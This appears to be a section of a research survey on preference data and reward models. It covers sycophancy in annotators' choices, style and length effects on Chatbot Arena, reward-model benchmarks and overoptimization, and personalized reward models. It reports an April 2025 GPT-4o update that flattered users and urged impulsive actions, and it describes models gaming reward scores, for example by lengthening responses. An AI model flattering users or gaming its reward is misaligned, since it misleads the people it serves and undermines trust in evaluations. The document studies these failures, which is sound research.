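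People's liking for agreement may also be weaker in ordinary preference data than these experiments suggest. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade how agreeable responses were in three datasets, including Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries. They subtracted the share of comparisons in which the preferred response was less agreeable from the share in which it was more agreeable:

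| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 points | +8.6 points | +1.5 points |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 points | +14.2 points | +4.1 points |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 points | +23.4 points | −2.3 points |

In many pairs, the two responses were equally agreeable. When they differed, annotators preferred the more agreeable one about 59 per cent of the time in the first two datasets and 52 per cent in Community Alignment. This is partly a preference for responses that agree with a user who is right.

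The large figure for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena is more worrying. Chatbot Arena voters are real users, who may enjoy hearing that they are right, whereas HH-RLHF annotators were told to choose as if they had written the requests. This difference could explain the results, but so could the different claims and responses in the two datasets. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the measured preference depends partly on who is asked and what kind of judgment they are told to make.

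### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the addition of a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

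OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific evaluation for sycophancy and went ahead. The user trial was a poor safeguard against sycophancy because, if users' approval had helped to cause the flattery, the users in the trial were likely to approve of it too.

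The users probably did like the replies. A thumbs-up usually records a reaction to one reply, so there is little reason to think users were trying and failing to apply OpenAI's standard, the Model Spec. This published description of how the company's models should behave explicitly discourages sycophancy.

It is less clear whether users would have kept liking the flattering responses. OpenAI said in its first statement, quoted by the blogger Willison (2025), that it had focused too much on "short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A user may enjoy praise for a business plan at first and later wish the model had pointed out the flaw. Anyone who interprets the score as measuring preference therefore has to specify when the preference counts. OpenAI also wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that no single default could suit every preference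 among 500 million weekly users.

The case is only indirect evidence about Bradley–Terry scores. Users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to a single reply rather than comparing two, and in its account, OpenAI doesn't explain how it turned these ratings into rewards or how much of the change they caused.

### Length, formatting and tone on leaderboards

Chatbot Arena ranks whole language models by applying the Bradley–Terry model to users' votes. In August 2024 the group that ran it tried to remove the influence of style, as LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes. It added four terms to the formula:

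P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

The β values are the strengths of the two language models. Each z is the difference between the two answers on one feature (length, headers, bold text or lists), divided by the sum of their values for that feature and then normalized. A gap of 20 tokens therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. The γ values, which the regression estimates together with the strengths, measure how strongly each feature is associated with winning.

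Length had by far the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If two models are equally strong and their answers differ only in length, by one unit on the normalized scale, the longer answer should win 56 per cent of the time. That is a small advantage in one vote, but many models had similar scores, so some of them moved a long way:

| Model | Rank on all prompts, before and after control | Rank on hard prompts, before and after control |
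|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 to 11 | 4 to 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 to 18 | 5 to 13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 to 4 | 2 to 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 to 10 | 14 to 7 |

The estimated effect of a feature also depends on which other features are in the formula. The coefficient for lists was 0.111 when the formula included only formatting, and fell to 0.031 when length was added. Answers with lists tend to be longer, so a formula without length attributes some of the effect of length to lists.

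*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to emojis and tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 per cent of the time. After the adjustment, Claude 3.7 rose in the ranking, while Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 fell. In an earlier statement that Willison quotes, the Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

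We can't tell from votes on a public website whether people chose a long answer because they mistook its length for thoroughness, because they enjoyed reading it or because it contained something useful. As for tone, very negative answers beat neutral ones 54 per cent of the time, and Chen and colleagues suggest that this reflects prompts such as "Roast me". A harsh answer to that prompt does what the user asked, so removing the effect of tone would also remove some of the credit for following instructions.

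### Deciding what counts as style

Suppose model A beats model B in 60 per cent of votes, a gap of 0.41 in Bradley–Terry score, and A's longer answers account for 0.25 of that gap. Subtracting the effect of length leaves a gap of 0.16, or a win rate of 54 per cent. The 54 per cent figure is the better measure of quality if the extra text is padding, but the 60 per cent figure is better if the extra text is a worked solution that the user needed.

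The regression can't determine which features are confounders and which are part of quality. An analyst could add the number of correct claims as a fifth feature, and the formula would remove the effect of accuracy in the same way. Nobody would call the result a fairer measure of quality, but only because we already believe accuracy is part of quality. LMSYS accepts that what counts as a confounder is partly a matter of interpretation, and notes that step-by-step reasoning can make an answer both longer and better.

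LMSYS hopes to run randomized trials, which would better estimate how many votes are due to response length but wouldn't show whether those votes are mistakes. The same problem would arise if a developer penalized all agreement to reduce flattery, because the reward model would also give lower scores to responses that agree with a user who is right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues avoid this by first judging whether the user's claim is valid, which requires a standard from outside the comparisons.

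### A biased score or a misused one

A defender of the preference reading can say that nothing was wrong with the scores. Arena voters chose long, cheerful answers, and the original leaderboard correctly reflected their choices. ChatGPT users liked the GPT-4o update, as expected from their feedback. The mistake was to treat that as enough reason to release a model. OpenAI similarly writes that "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly". On this view, the remedy is to leave the measure of preference unchanged and combine it with other rewards, such as one for following the Model Spec.

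This reply works less well for Wen and colleagues' evaluators. A score fitted to their approvals might predict new approvals perfectly, but saying that they preferred the wrong answers leaves out that they were trying to find correct ones. An evaluator shown the answer key would presumably withdraw a mistaken approval.

The quality reading explains that case more naturally. A kitchen scale that always reads 20 grams too high still measures weight, and its owner can correct it. Similarly, annotators who fall for persuasive arguments still provide information about correctness. A developer can give them more time, let them check sources, or adjust for their usual errors.

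Detecting errors in a preference score as a measure of quality requires an independent standard of quality. Answer keys provide one for reading questions and programs. The Reddit verdicts provide one only if the community judges the quarrel better than the people in it, and Chatbot Arena has no equivalent for most of its prompts. Adjusting its scores for length is therefore a correction only if one has already decided that the extra length was worth nothing. LMSYS published the ranking both with and without style control, which let readers make that decision for themselves.

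## Benchmarks and gold reward models that assume a correct ranking

LMSYS could publish two rankings because nobody had marked any Chatbot Arena answer as correct. Developers of a reward model benchmark can't do the same, because they collect two or more responses to each prompt and mark one as correct. The reward model scores each response separately, and its accuracy is the share of prompts for which the marked response scores highest. What that accuracy measures depends on how the developers decided which response to mark.

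### Where the correct answers come from

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the most widely used benchmark of this kind. Its coding items pair a working program with a buggy one, and its math items pair a reference solution with a language model's wrong answer. Many of the easier chat items pair a strong language model's response with a weak one's, while the harder ones often pair a good answer with a fluent answer to a slightly different question. In the safety items, the preferred response refuses a dangerous request or answers a harmless one that contains alarming words.

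Lambert and colleagues write that when one answer is better for factual or clear qualitative reasons, a good reward model will always choose it. This treats the model's score as a measure of quality. They also tested reward models on older datasets of mostly ordinary human choices, but gave these half the weight of the other sections, partly because of noise. The top model in their 2024 results scored 97.3 per cent on reasoning and 74.3 per cent on the older datasets.

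*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder by using mostly new prompts from real users and giving most prompts four responses, only one of them correct. Scores fell by about 20 points, and the four-response format alone could explain much of the drop. If a reward model has an independent 90 per cent chance of ranking the correct response above each wrong one, it has only a 73 per cent chance of ranking it above all three.

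The benchmark has six parts, and the last column gives the results of the reward model with the highest average in the 2025 paper, 84.1 per cent:

| Part | What makes a response correct | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Two language models both judge it accurate | 84.6% |
| Precise instructions | A program confirms that it obeys a constraint, such as an emoji after every sentence | 66.3% |
| Math | It matches the most common answer from several models, and a person confirms it | 77.6% |
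| Safety | It follows a written policy on refusals | 96.7% |
| Focus | It answers the prompt, while the other three answer altered versions | 98.4% |
| Ties | It is one of several acceptable answers | 81.2% |

More recently, *R-Align* (2026) reports 87.9 per cent for Qwen3-14B, a language model acting as a judge.

Malik and colleagues created some of the factual errors deliberately, by instructing language models to insert subtle mistakes into some of their answers. One answer about cricket, for example, includes a made-up "bat-smacking bonus". Reward models detected these planted errors more easily than natural ones, so a benchmark built only from responses with planted errors could overstate how well a reward model catches ordinary mistakes.

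RM-Bench reuses RewardBench's prompts but varies the style and length of the responses. According to *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, RM-Bench tests whether reward models can detect subtle changes in content without being biased by style. The best of 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues tested on it scored 71.2 per cent. JudgeBench, which tests language models acting as judges, also pairs correct answers with incorrect ones.

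*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes Preference Proxy Evaluations, a benchmark that keeps preference labels separate from correctness labels. One part contains 16,038 votes by Chatbot Arena users. The other has 2,555 prompts from existing tests in math, coding, science, general knowledge and instruction following, with 32 responses to each. A program or answer key determines which responses are correct. The errors arose naturally, and because the same language model wrote all the responses to a prompt, a reward model can't succeed by recognizing which model wrote the better one. In 2024 the best reward model picked the correct response in 69 per cent of pairs on average.

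### What the labels presuppose

These items fall into four groups:

| Kind of item | Source of the label | Reading | What an error means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math, code and facts | A checked answer | Quality | The reward model favored a wrong answer |
| Damaged or off-topic responses | The benchmark's authors, who spoiled the alternatives | Quality | The reward model missed a planted flaw |
| Refusals | A written policy | Quality, by the policy's standard | The reward model favored a violation |
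| Arena comparisons | One user's vote | Preference | The reward model disagreed with that user |

On the procedural reading, every row compares the outputs of two procedures, and calling one of them correct adds nothing to the comparison.

Refusals are the clearest cases where a benchmark can penalize the response people would choose. One prompt in RewardBench 2 asks for a guide to building a tattoo gun at home. The response labeled correct refuses because of the health risks, and the other three give instructions. Someone who wanted the guide would presumably prefer one of those three. A reward model that accurately predicted such users' choices would lose points on this prompt, even though Malik and colleagues left the most contested kinds of request out of the benchmark.

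Frick and colleagues try to connect the two kinds of label by assuming that expert humans would always prefer correct answers to incorrect ones. This assumption is plausible for a math problem but less so for a formatting rule, since an expert may prefer an excellent answer that breaks the rule to a poor one that obeys it. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't clear which of those answers is better. They therefore drew all four responses to each such prompt from the same language model, so that general quality would vary less.

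The "ties" items can also penalize score differences between correct answers, which the preference reading would treat as information. If a prompt asks for a color of the rainbow, "red" and "green" are both correct. To do well, a reward model must score every correct answer above every incorrect one, and the gap between the two groups must exceed the spread among the correct answers. Scores of 3 for "red", 2 for "green" and 1.5 for "brown" fail the second condition, because the spread is 1 and the gap is only 0.5. But if 73 per cent of annotators preferred "red" to "green", the Bradley–Terry formula requires a difference of 1. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) drops these items from its tests because its judges have to pick a single best response.

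Tests of correctness and tests of human choices may still favor the same reward models. Across their 17 models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 between RewardBench 2 scores and accuracy on the Arena votes. But three of those models were deliberately trained on reversed labels, so they do poorly on any test. Without them, the published scores give a correlation of about 0.46 between RewardBench 2 and the Arena votes, compared with 0.78 between RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench. Both kinds of test therefore give terrible reward models low scores, but they rank the decent ones much less consistently.

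### How high a score can go

Suppose 70 per cent of annotators choose the majority response on every pair, and a benchmark records one annotator's vote for each. A reward model that always prefers the majority response will match 70 per cent of the votes, and no model given only the prompt and the responses can be expected to do better. If the benchmark records the majority response instead, the same reward model scores 100 per cent. If the label is the majority of three votes, the highest expected score is 78 per cent.

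The remaining 30 per cent of errors on individual votes occur because some voters were in the minority, not because the reward model is at fault. On majority labels, each error means that the reward model misjudged what most annotators choose. On verified answers, a perfect predictor of the majority scores 90 per cent if most annotators pick the wrong answer on a tenth of the pairs, because it reproduces their errors.

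The ceiling is harder to estimate when the split between annotators varies from pair to pair. Lambert and colleagues say that disagreement between annotators limits accuracy on some older datasets to between 60 and 70 per cent. If those figures are rates of agreement between two annotators, the true ceilings may be higher. An agreement rate of 70 per cent means a ceiling of 70 per cent if annotators are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, but 82 per cent if they split in the same proportion on every pair.

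The maximum possible accuracy on the Arena votes is also unknown. The highest accuracy that Frick and colleagues report is 68.6 per cent, for a group of language models judging together, and Qwen3-14B, which did so well on RewardBench 2, gets 65.2 per cent in *R-Align*. The group has achieved 93 per cent of the possible improvement over guessing if the maximum is 70 per cent, but only about half if it is 85 per cent. One vote per pair can't show which maximum is closer to the truth, so a benchmark of this kind would be much more informative if several users voted on a sample of the same pairs.

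### The gold reward model

A benchmark uses a fixed set of responses, but during RLHF the language model keeps producing new ones. Studying how well the reward model scores these requires correct rankings for them too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gets those rankings from another reward model instead of from people.

Their *gold reward model* was the InstructGPT reward model, which has 6 billion parameters. The researchers used it to score pairs of responses and always labeled the higher-scoring one as preferred, which gave them 100,000 comparisons. In the main experiments, they trained smaller *proxy* reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores. They optimized with either reinforcement learning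 or *best-of-n sampling*, in which the language model writes n responses and the one with the highest proxy score is selected.

At first both scores rose. With further optimization the proxy score kept rising while the gold score fell, a pattern called *overoptimization*. The gold score followed simple curves:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

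Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the language model's output has moved from its starting point. The gold score starts at zero. The constants α and β depend on the proxy's size and the amount of data. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

If the first curve has the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1 when d is 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 147 responses. Picking the best of 60,000 raises d to about 3.2 and lowers the gold score to 0.66. The researchers proposed the formula from data on up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced overoptimization, while proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

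### What "gold" leaves out

The gold reward model learned from the choices of InstructGPT's contractors, so it is no closer to an external standard of quality than ordinary reward models are. The experiment measures how one reward model's scores diverge from another's.

Suppose the gold score rewards accuracy and a confident tone, and the proxy has learned to reward length as well. If optimization makes responses more confident but no more accurate, both scores rise and the gold curve shows an improvement. Only the extra length can appear as overoptimization. Similarly, if the contractors rewarded hedging because of their instructions, a proxy that learned to reward it too would count as accurate.

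Gao and colleagues concede this. They distinguish the mismatch between the reward model and its labels from the mismatch between the labels and what people intend, and say the main limitation of their work is that it does not capture the second. They also warn that the results may not carry over to real settings because reward models tend to be correlated. The gold model and the proxies share an architecture, so they may make the same errors, which comparing them would not reveal.

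The main argument for this design is cost. Measuring small changes in preference at many stages of training takes a huge number of human labels, whereas the gold model can label every new response cheaply and consistently. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) also justifies making the gold model much larger than the proxy, because the difference in size imitates the fact that human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture.

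The design also isolates one source of error. The gold model is by definition the source of the labels, so any gap between the two scores must come from imperfect learning, even if the gold model has faults. Real reward models learn imperfectly from people in much the same way. Overoptimization therefore doesn't support the quality reading in particular. It is just as much a problem if the score is only meant to describe what annotators prefer, because the score stops doing so once a language model has been trained on it.

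Later experiments replace the gold score with other standards. Frick and colleagues had reward models pick the best of up to 32 responses and checked the picks against verified answers. On a coding test, many reward models made worse picks as the number of responses grew. This is overoptimization against a standard that doesn't come from human choices, though that standard covers only tasks with checkable answers.

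They also collected new human judgments. Nine reward models each ranked responses to the same 8,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a copy of the same language model on each set of rankings. Chatbot Arena users then cast 12,190 votes without knowing which model was which. The best of the nine copies would beat the original language model in about 55 per cent of votes. Four copies scored slightly below the original, but within the margin of error. These votes measure preference directly, but collecting them was very expensive even for nine reward models.

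### Does accuracy predict a better language model?

In the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert calls accuracy on tests like RewardBench "a proxy for a proxy". Developers want a good language model, and accuracy on these tests is at best an indirect sign that a reward model will help produce one.

A reward model's RewardBench 2 score is a fairly reliable sign of how well it will do in best-of-n sampling. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 responses to each question in areas such as math, coding and general knowledge. The correlation between the models' RewardBench 2 scores and the quality of their choices was 0.87. Using different prompts from the benchmark made this a more demanding check, but the two tasks are very similar, because in both the reward model has to pick a good response from a fixed set.

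Reinforcement learning gave quite different results. Malik and colleagues used each of 17 reward models to train the same language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training.

| Reward model built from | RewardBench 2 score | Language model after training | Best-of-16 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 49.8 | 60.2 | 48.0 |
| Tulu | 68.7 | 59.8 | 52.4 |
| Llama | 72.9 | 54.5 | 56.4 |

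The reward model with the highest benchmark score was the best of the 17 at picking responses, yet training with it barely improved the language model. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the two models coming from different families, since reward models did much better when they came from the same family as the language model being trained. Reward models from the same family also did worse if they had been trained only on a different set of prompts from the one used in reinforcement learning. When both the family and the prompts matched, all reward models that scored about 50 or more worked roughly equally well. Malik and colleagues advise copying the recipe behind a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself.

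Frick and colleagues found that accuracy on Arena votes predicted the popularity of their nine language models better than accuracy on verified answers did. Their benchmark's overall correlation with popularity was 0.77, while RewardBench scores were negatively correlated with popularity among these strong reward models. Because popularity was measured among Arena users, it isn't surprising that other Arena votes predicted it best. When the researchers adjusted the outcome for style, the votes became slightly less predictive, but the verified answers didn't. Which benchmark is more predictive therefore depends partly on whether a better language model means a more popular one or a more accurate one.

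Newer studies also find that benchmark scores miss failures that appear during training. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a higher RewardBench score didn't necessarily lead to better results on ArenaHard, another test of chat responses. Training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise the reward by making responses longer, while training with a 72-billion-parameter one kept their length much more stable. *R-Align* used two reward models with comparable accuracy on three benchmarks to train separate copies of Qwen3-8B. The reward climbed steadily for both copies, but while one kept improving on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following, the other's performance collapsed.

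A benchmark could hardly have predicted that collapse, because the responses that caused it probably didn't exist until training produced them. Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of score differences. Malik and colleagues cite work by Razin and colleagues showing that a reward model trains a language model better when its scores for different responses vary enough. A reward model could put every pair in the right order and still train a language model poorly because its scores are nearly equal.

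### Correct for whom?

In all of these benchmarks, each comparison has one correct response (or several, in the case of ties), which is the same for every user. Other benchmarks grade a reward model on what a particular user wants, so an error means that the model misjudged that user, even if it chose the response that most people prefer.

The maximum accuracy is also higher for a reward model that takes the user's identity as an input, because it can correctly predict the preferences of users in the minority too. Only inconsistency in each user's own choices then limits its accuracy.

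*Personalized RewardBench* tested whether its scores predict which reward models are most useful for best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. Its scores were better predictors than those of two alternatives built from Chatbot Arena and PRISM, but the evidence is modest. For reinforcement learning, the rank correlation between the reward models' benchmark scores and their results was 0.37, compared with 0.14 for PRISM and 0.03 for Chatbot Arena. On a second measure, which mainly rewards placing the best models near the top, the benchmark scored 0.93, but the two alternatives also scored 0.70 and 0.66, even though their rankings are almost unrelated to the results.

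## Reward models fitted to individual annotators

An ordinary reward model gives a long answer the same score whether the reader likes detail or not. An annotator-conditioned reward model also takes the person judging as an input, so the same answer can score high for one reader and low for another. Such a model could still be used to measure quality rather than preference, even though the quality of an answer shouldn't depend on who reads it. Test designers have long estimated a term for each rater so that they can remove the rater's influence from the result.

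### Inferring a person from past choices

Most users supply too few comparisons to train a reward model of their own. Variational preference learning, which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead describes each user by a short list of unobserved numbers, z. A network called an encoder reads some of the user's past choices and returns a probability distribution q(z) over what z might be. The reward model then scores each response using a value of z drawn from that distribution. Training adjusts both networks to maximize

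average over z of [Σ ln σ(r(chosen, z) − r(rejected, z))] − KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

The first part rewards correct predictions, as in ordinary Bradley–Terry training. The second is a penalty that grows as q(z) moves away from p(z), the distribution for a user about whom nothing is known. The penalty discourages confident estimates of z based on little data.

Suppose users are of two equally common types. One picks the shorter response 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. A single reward model gives everyone a 50 per cent chance of picking the shorter response. If a new user picks the shorter response three times in a row, the odds that they belong to the first type are 0.8³ to 0.2³, or 64 to 1. The predicted chance that they pick the shorter response next time rises to 79 per cent.

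### Shared reward functions with personal weights

A second design assumes that people's tastes are different mixtures of the same few ingredients. *LoRe* (2025) learns a small set of reward functions that all users share, along with each user's weights on them. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) writes the score for user u as

r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀ V w_u

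Here e(x, y) is the network's internal representation of the prompt and response, each column of V is one shared reward function, and w_u holds the user's weights on those functions. If the representation has 4,096 numbers, fitting a separate linear model for each person would take 4,096 weights per person, while using five shared functions takes only five.

Training fits V and the weights together on choices labeled by user, using the usual Bradley–Terry loss. For a new user, LoRe keeps the shared functions fixed and estimates only the weights. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025), which uses a similar design, this step is an ordinary logistic regression on a few dozen pairs ranked by the user. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) aims to use fewer pairs by choosing those for which the user's answer would reduce uncertainty the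 most. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) combines the two designs, with an encoder that infers a distribution for the user and derives the weights from it.

Suppose a model gives each user personal weights on two shared functions, one that rewards detail and one that rewards warmth. Response y₁ scores 2 for detail and 0 for warmth, while y₂ scores 0 and 1. A user who cares only about detail has a score gap of 2 and picks y₁ 88 per cent of the time. A user who cares only about warmth has a gap of −1 and picks y₂ 73 per cent of the time. If half the users are of each kind, the best a single model can do is predict y₁ for everyone, which is right about 58 per cent of the time. The model with personal weights is right about 81 per cent of the time. But a user who mainly wants jokes would gain little from personal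 weights, because neither shared function rewards jokes.

### How much personal models gain

Gains in practice depend on how much people's choices differ and how much the available information reveals about them. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (2025), Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis sort users into types and train a separate language model for each type. They simulated users from opinion polls in Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, with 32 answers per user. With countries weighted by their share of the data, the type-specific models predicted 74.2 per cent of choices and a single model 73.9 per cent. Even models trained with the users' countries known reached only 74.8 per cent, because people within a country disagree too.

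*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports a larger gain with real users. Its model takes stored facts about a user as input, along with the two responses. It predicted 72.8 per cent of clear preferences among people who were not in its training data, while a language model judge given the same facts predicted 59.6 per cent and existing reward models averaged 58.8 per cent. However, the new model applies the same weights to everyone, and in the example the paper describes, nine of its twelve features describe only the response. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning what the study's participants generally liked.

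Personal information can also add very little. In *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms*, Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues (2025) used comments that individual Reddit users had written elsewhere to predict whether those users would blame the poster in a dispute. The best accuracy in their comparison of sampling methods was 71.4 per cent, but about 70 per cent of verdicts cleared the poster, so always guessing "not to blame" would have been nearly as accurate.

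### Choosing whose judgments count

A developer who can predict each person's judgment still has to decide what to do when one answer must serve everybody. In *jury learning*, which Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, the developer specifies the make-up of a jury. The model then predicts how annotators who fit that description would judge an item and combines the predictions.

In the college admissions example, 80 per cent of users would rather not read about the Pell Grant. A jury of twelve that mirrors the users would leave it out, but a jury with seven low-income students would include it, even though the model's predictions about each person are the same. Jury learning makes explicit the choice of whose judgments count, but it can't determine which jury is right. Choosing a jury by demographic group also assumes that group membership predicts judgment. Henderson and colleagues cite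 a study by Orlikowski and colleagues in which adding such groups to models of individual annotators did not significantly improve the models.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, favor averaging the personal scores. Their argument relies on the fact that Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero. Suppose user A's scores for two responses are 1 and 2, and user B's are 4 and 2. A rule that protects the worst-off user picks the second response, because its lowest score is 2 and the first's is 1. Adding 5 to both of A's scores doesn't change A's predicted choices, but the rule now picks the first response. The average favors the first response by 0.5 in both cases.

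Averaging people's scores gives more weight to those who choose more consistently, even if their preferences are no stronger, because consistency stretches the scale of a person's scores and widens the gaps between them. Shirali and colleagues call the choice of aggregation a social and policy question.

### What anonymous choices cannot reveal

All these methods need to know which choices came from the same person, and many datasets don't record this. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that with one pairwise choice per user, even infinitely many users may not be enough to recover the types. Suppose half the users prefer longer responses and the other half prefer shorter ones equally strongly. If the longer response leads by d for the first group, it trails by d for the second, and the overall choice rate is

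½σ(d) + ½σ(−d) = ½

This holds for every pair, so the data look exactly as they would if nobody cared about length.

Asking each user to choose among three responses can solve the problem. Suppose a short, a medium and a long response score −2, 0 and 2 for the half of users who like length, and 2, 0 and −2 for the other half. Each group picks its favorite 87 per cent of the time and the medium response 12 per cent. Overall, users pick the short, medium and long responses 44, 12 and 44 per cent of the time, whereas indifferent users would pick each a third of the time. The general proof assumes that scores are weighted sums of known features, that the features vary enough, and that users' tastes don't affect which responses they see.

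Chidambaram and colleagues tested this on simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each user made one choice. The last column weights the accuracies by the size of each group:

| Training | First opposite type | Second opposite type | Third type | All users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% | 58.0% |
| Types inferred from choices between two | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% | 58.0% |
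| Types inferred from choices among three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Types known, with more data | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% | 74.4% |

Inferring annotators' types from pairwise choices gave no overall improvement, and inferring them from three-way choices gave only a small part of the improvement that knowing the types would give. The figures for inferred types are also biased upward, because they use whichever model suits each group best.

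Developers can instead collect many varied comparisons from each user. The number needed grows with the number of weights to estimate, which is why a small set of shared reward functions is useful. Shirali and colleagues show that even two choices from the same person help, because they let developers estimate how much people's score gaps vary and partly correct for that variation when training a single model.

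If one annotator of each type labels every pair, Shirali and colleagues can recover the average score exactly by keeping only the unanimous pairs. Suppose three types choose y₁ with probabilities 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4. All three choose y₁ 14.4 per cent of the time and all three choose y₂ 3.6 per cent of the time, so the odds are 4 to 1. The logarithm of 4 is the sum of the three types' score gaps, so the average gap is a third of that, or 0.46. In this example, the method discards 82 per cent of the labeled pairs. In a test with simulated annotators who liked long, short or medium-length texts, the method raised a reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6 to 93.9 per cent.

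Before personalizing a reward model, a developer also needs repeated choices from the same annotators, to check that their disagreement lasts. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that repeated choices still don't show how many annotators have no preference, but that letting annotators abstain does. If 70 per cent of forced choices go to one response, as many as 60 per cent of annotators could have no preference and be picking at random.

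### Models that estimate the rater in order to remove the rater

Dawid and Skene's algorithm also fits parameters to each annotator, but it uses them to estimate one true label. Testing agencies do something similar when a strict examiner and a lenient one mark different candidates. In the many-facet Rasch model, which Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, apply to ratings of hate speech, the log odds that rater j gives comment n the rating k instead of k − 1 on question i are

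θ_n − δ_i − α_j − τ_k

where θ_n is how hateful the comment is, δ_i is how hard it is to agree with the question, α_j is the rater's severity and τ_k is the threshold for the rating. If the other terms add up to 0.5, a rater with a severity of 0 gives the higher rating 62 per cent of the time and a rater with a severity of 1 does so 38 per cent of the time. The model attributes this difference to the raters and leaves θ_n unchanged.

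Sachdeva and Boudol placed nine language models on a scale set by human raters. The models differed from people in overall severity, and the difference also varied with the question and the group a comment targeted. Subtracting a single severity figure for each model therefore wouldn't make its ratings interchangeable with people's.

A judge's severity cancels out when it compares two responses, but favoritism toward one of them does not. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, therefore add terms to the Bradley–Terry formula for a judge's preference for particular language models, the order of the answers and their length. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations that language models judge, they estimated that GPT-4 gave models from its own developer a bonus of 0.411, enough to turn an even contest into a 60 per cent win rate for those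 models. The corrected ranking reversed the order of about a tenth of the pairs of models.

The estimate needs checking. Removing an unfair bonus should lower the ability estimates of the models that received it, but Katoch and colleagues report that those models moved up the most. Perhaps the other corrections outweighed the removal of the bonus, but the paper doesn't show this.

### Keeping or discarding the annotator's term

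Personalized reward models and rater models can both take the form

score of response y for annotator j = θ(y) + a_j(y)

where θ(y) is the part that all annotators share and a_j(y) is annotator j's departure from it. LoRe's formula fits this pattern if θ uses the average user's weights and a_j uses the difference between user j's weights and the average.

Suppose θ is 0.5 for a short answer and 0 for a long one, and annotator j's terms, a_j, are −0.6 and +0.6 respectively. With a_j included, the scores are −0.1 and 0.6, so the long answer wins. Without it, the short answer wins. The developer of a personal assistant built for j would keep the term, while the developer of an examiner would discard it as j's bias. The data, the loss and the fitted numbers can be identical in both cases. Conditioning on the annotator during training therefore doesn't commit a developer to the preference reading.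 The developer chooses a reading at deployment, when deciding whether to satisfy a_j or correct for it.

Discarding the annotators' terms doesn't make θ a measure of quality. The choices determine only the sum of the two terms, and developers usually separate them by making the annotators' terms average zero. θ is then the average of the annotators' scores, including any bias they all share.

A developer can also keep part of the term, adapting to a user's taste for short answers but not to their false beliefs. The developer has to separate the two because the fitted term combines them.

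### What serves a particular user

Keeping the annotator's term is also compatible with the quality reading if quality depends on the user. A beginner and an expert may need different explanations, and each can be wrong about which one would help. For example, a student who asks for help with algebra may choose a complete solution even though a hint would teach them more. For such a user, a_j combines what suits them with their mistakes about it, and we can't separate the two from choices alone.

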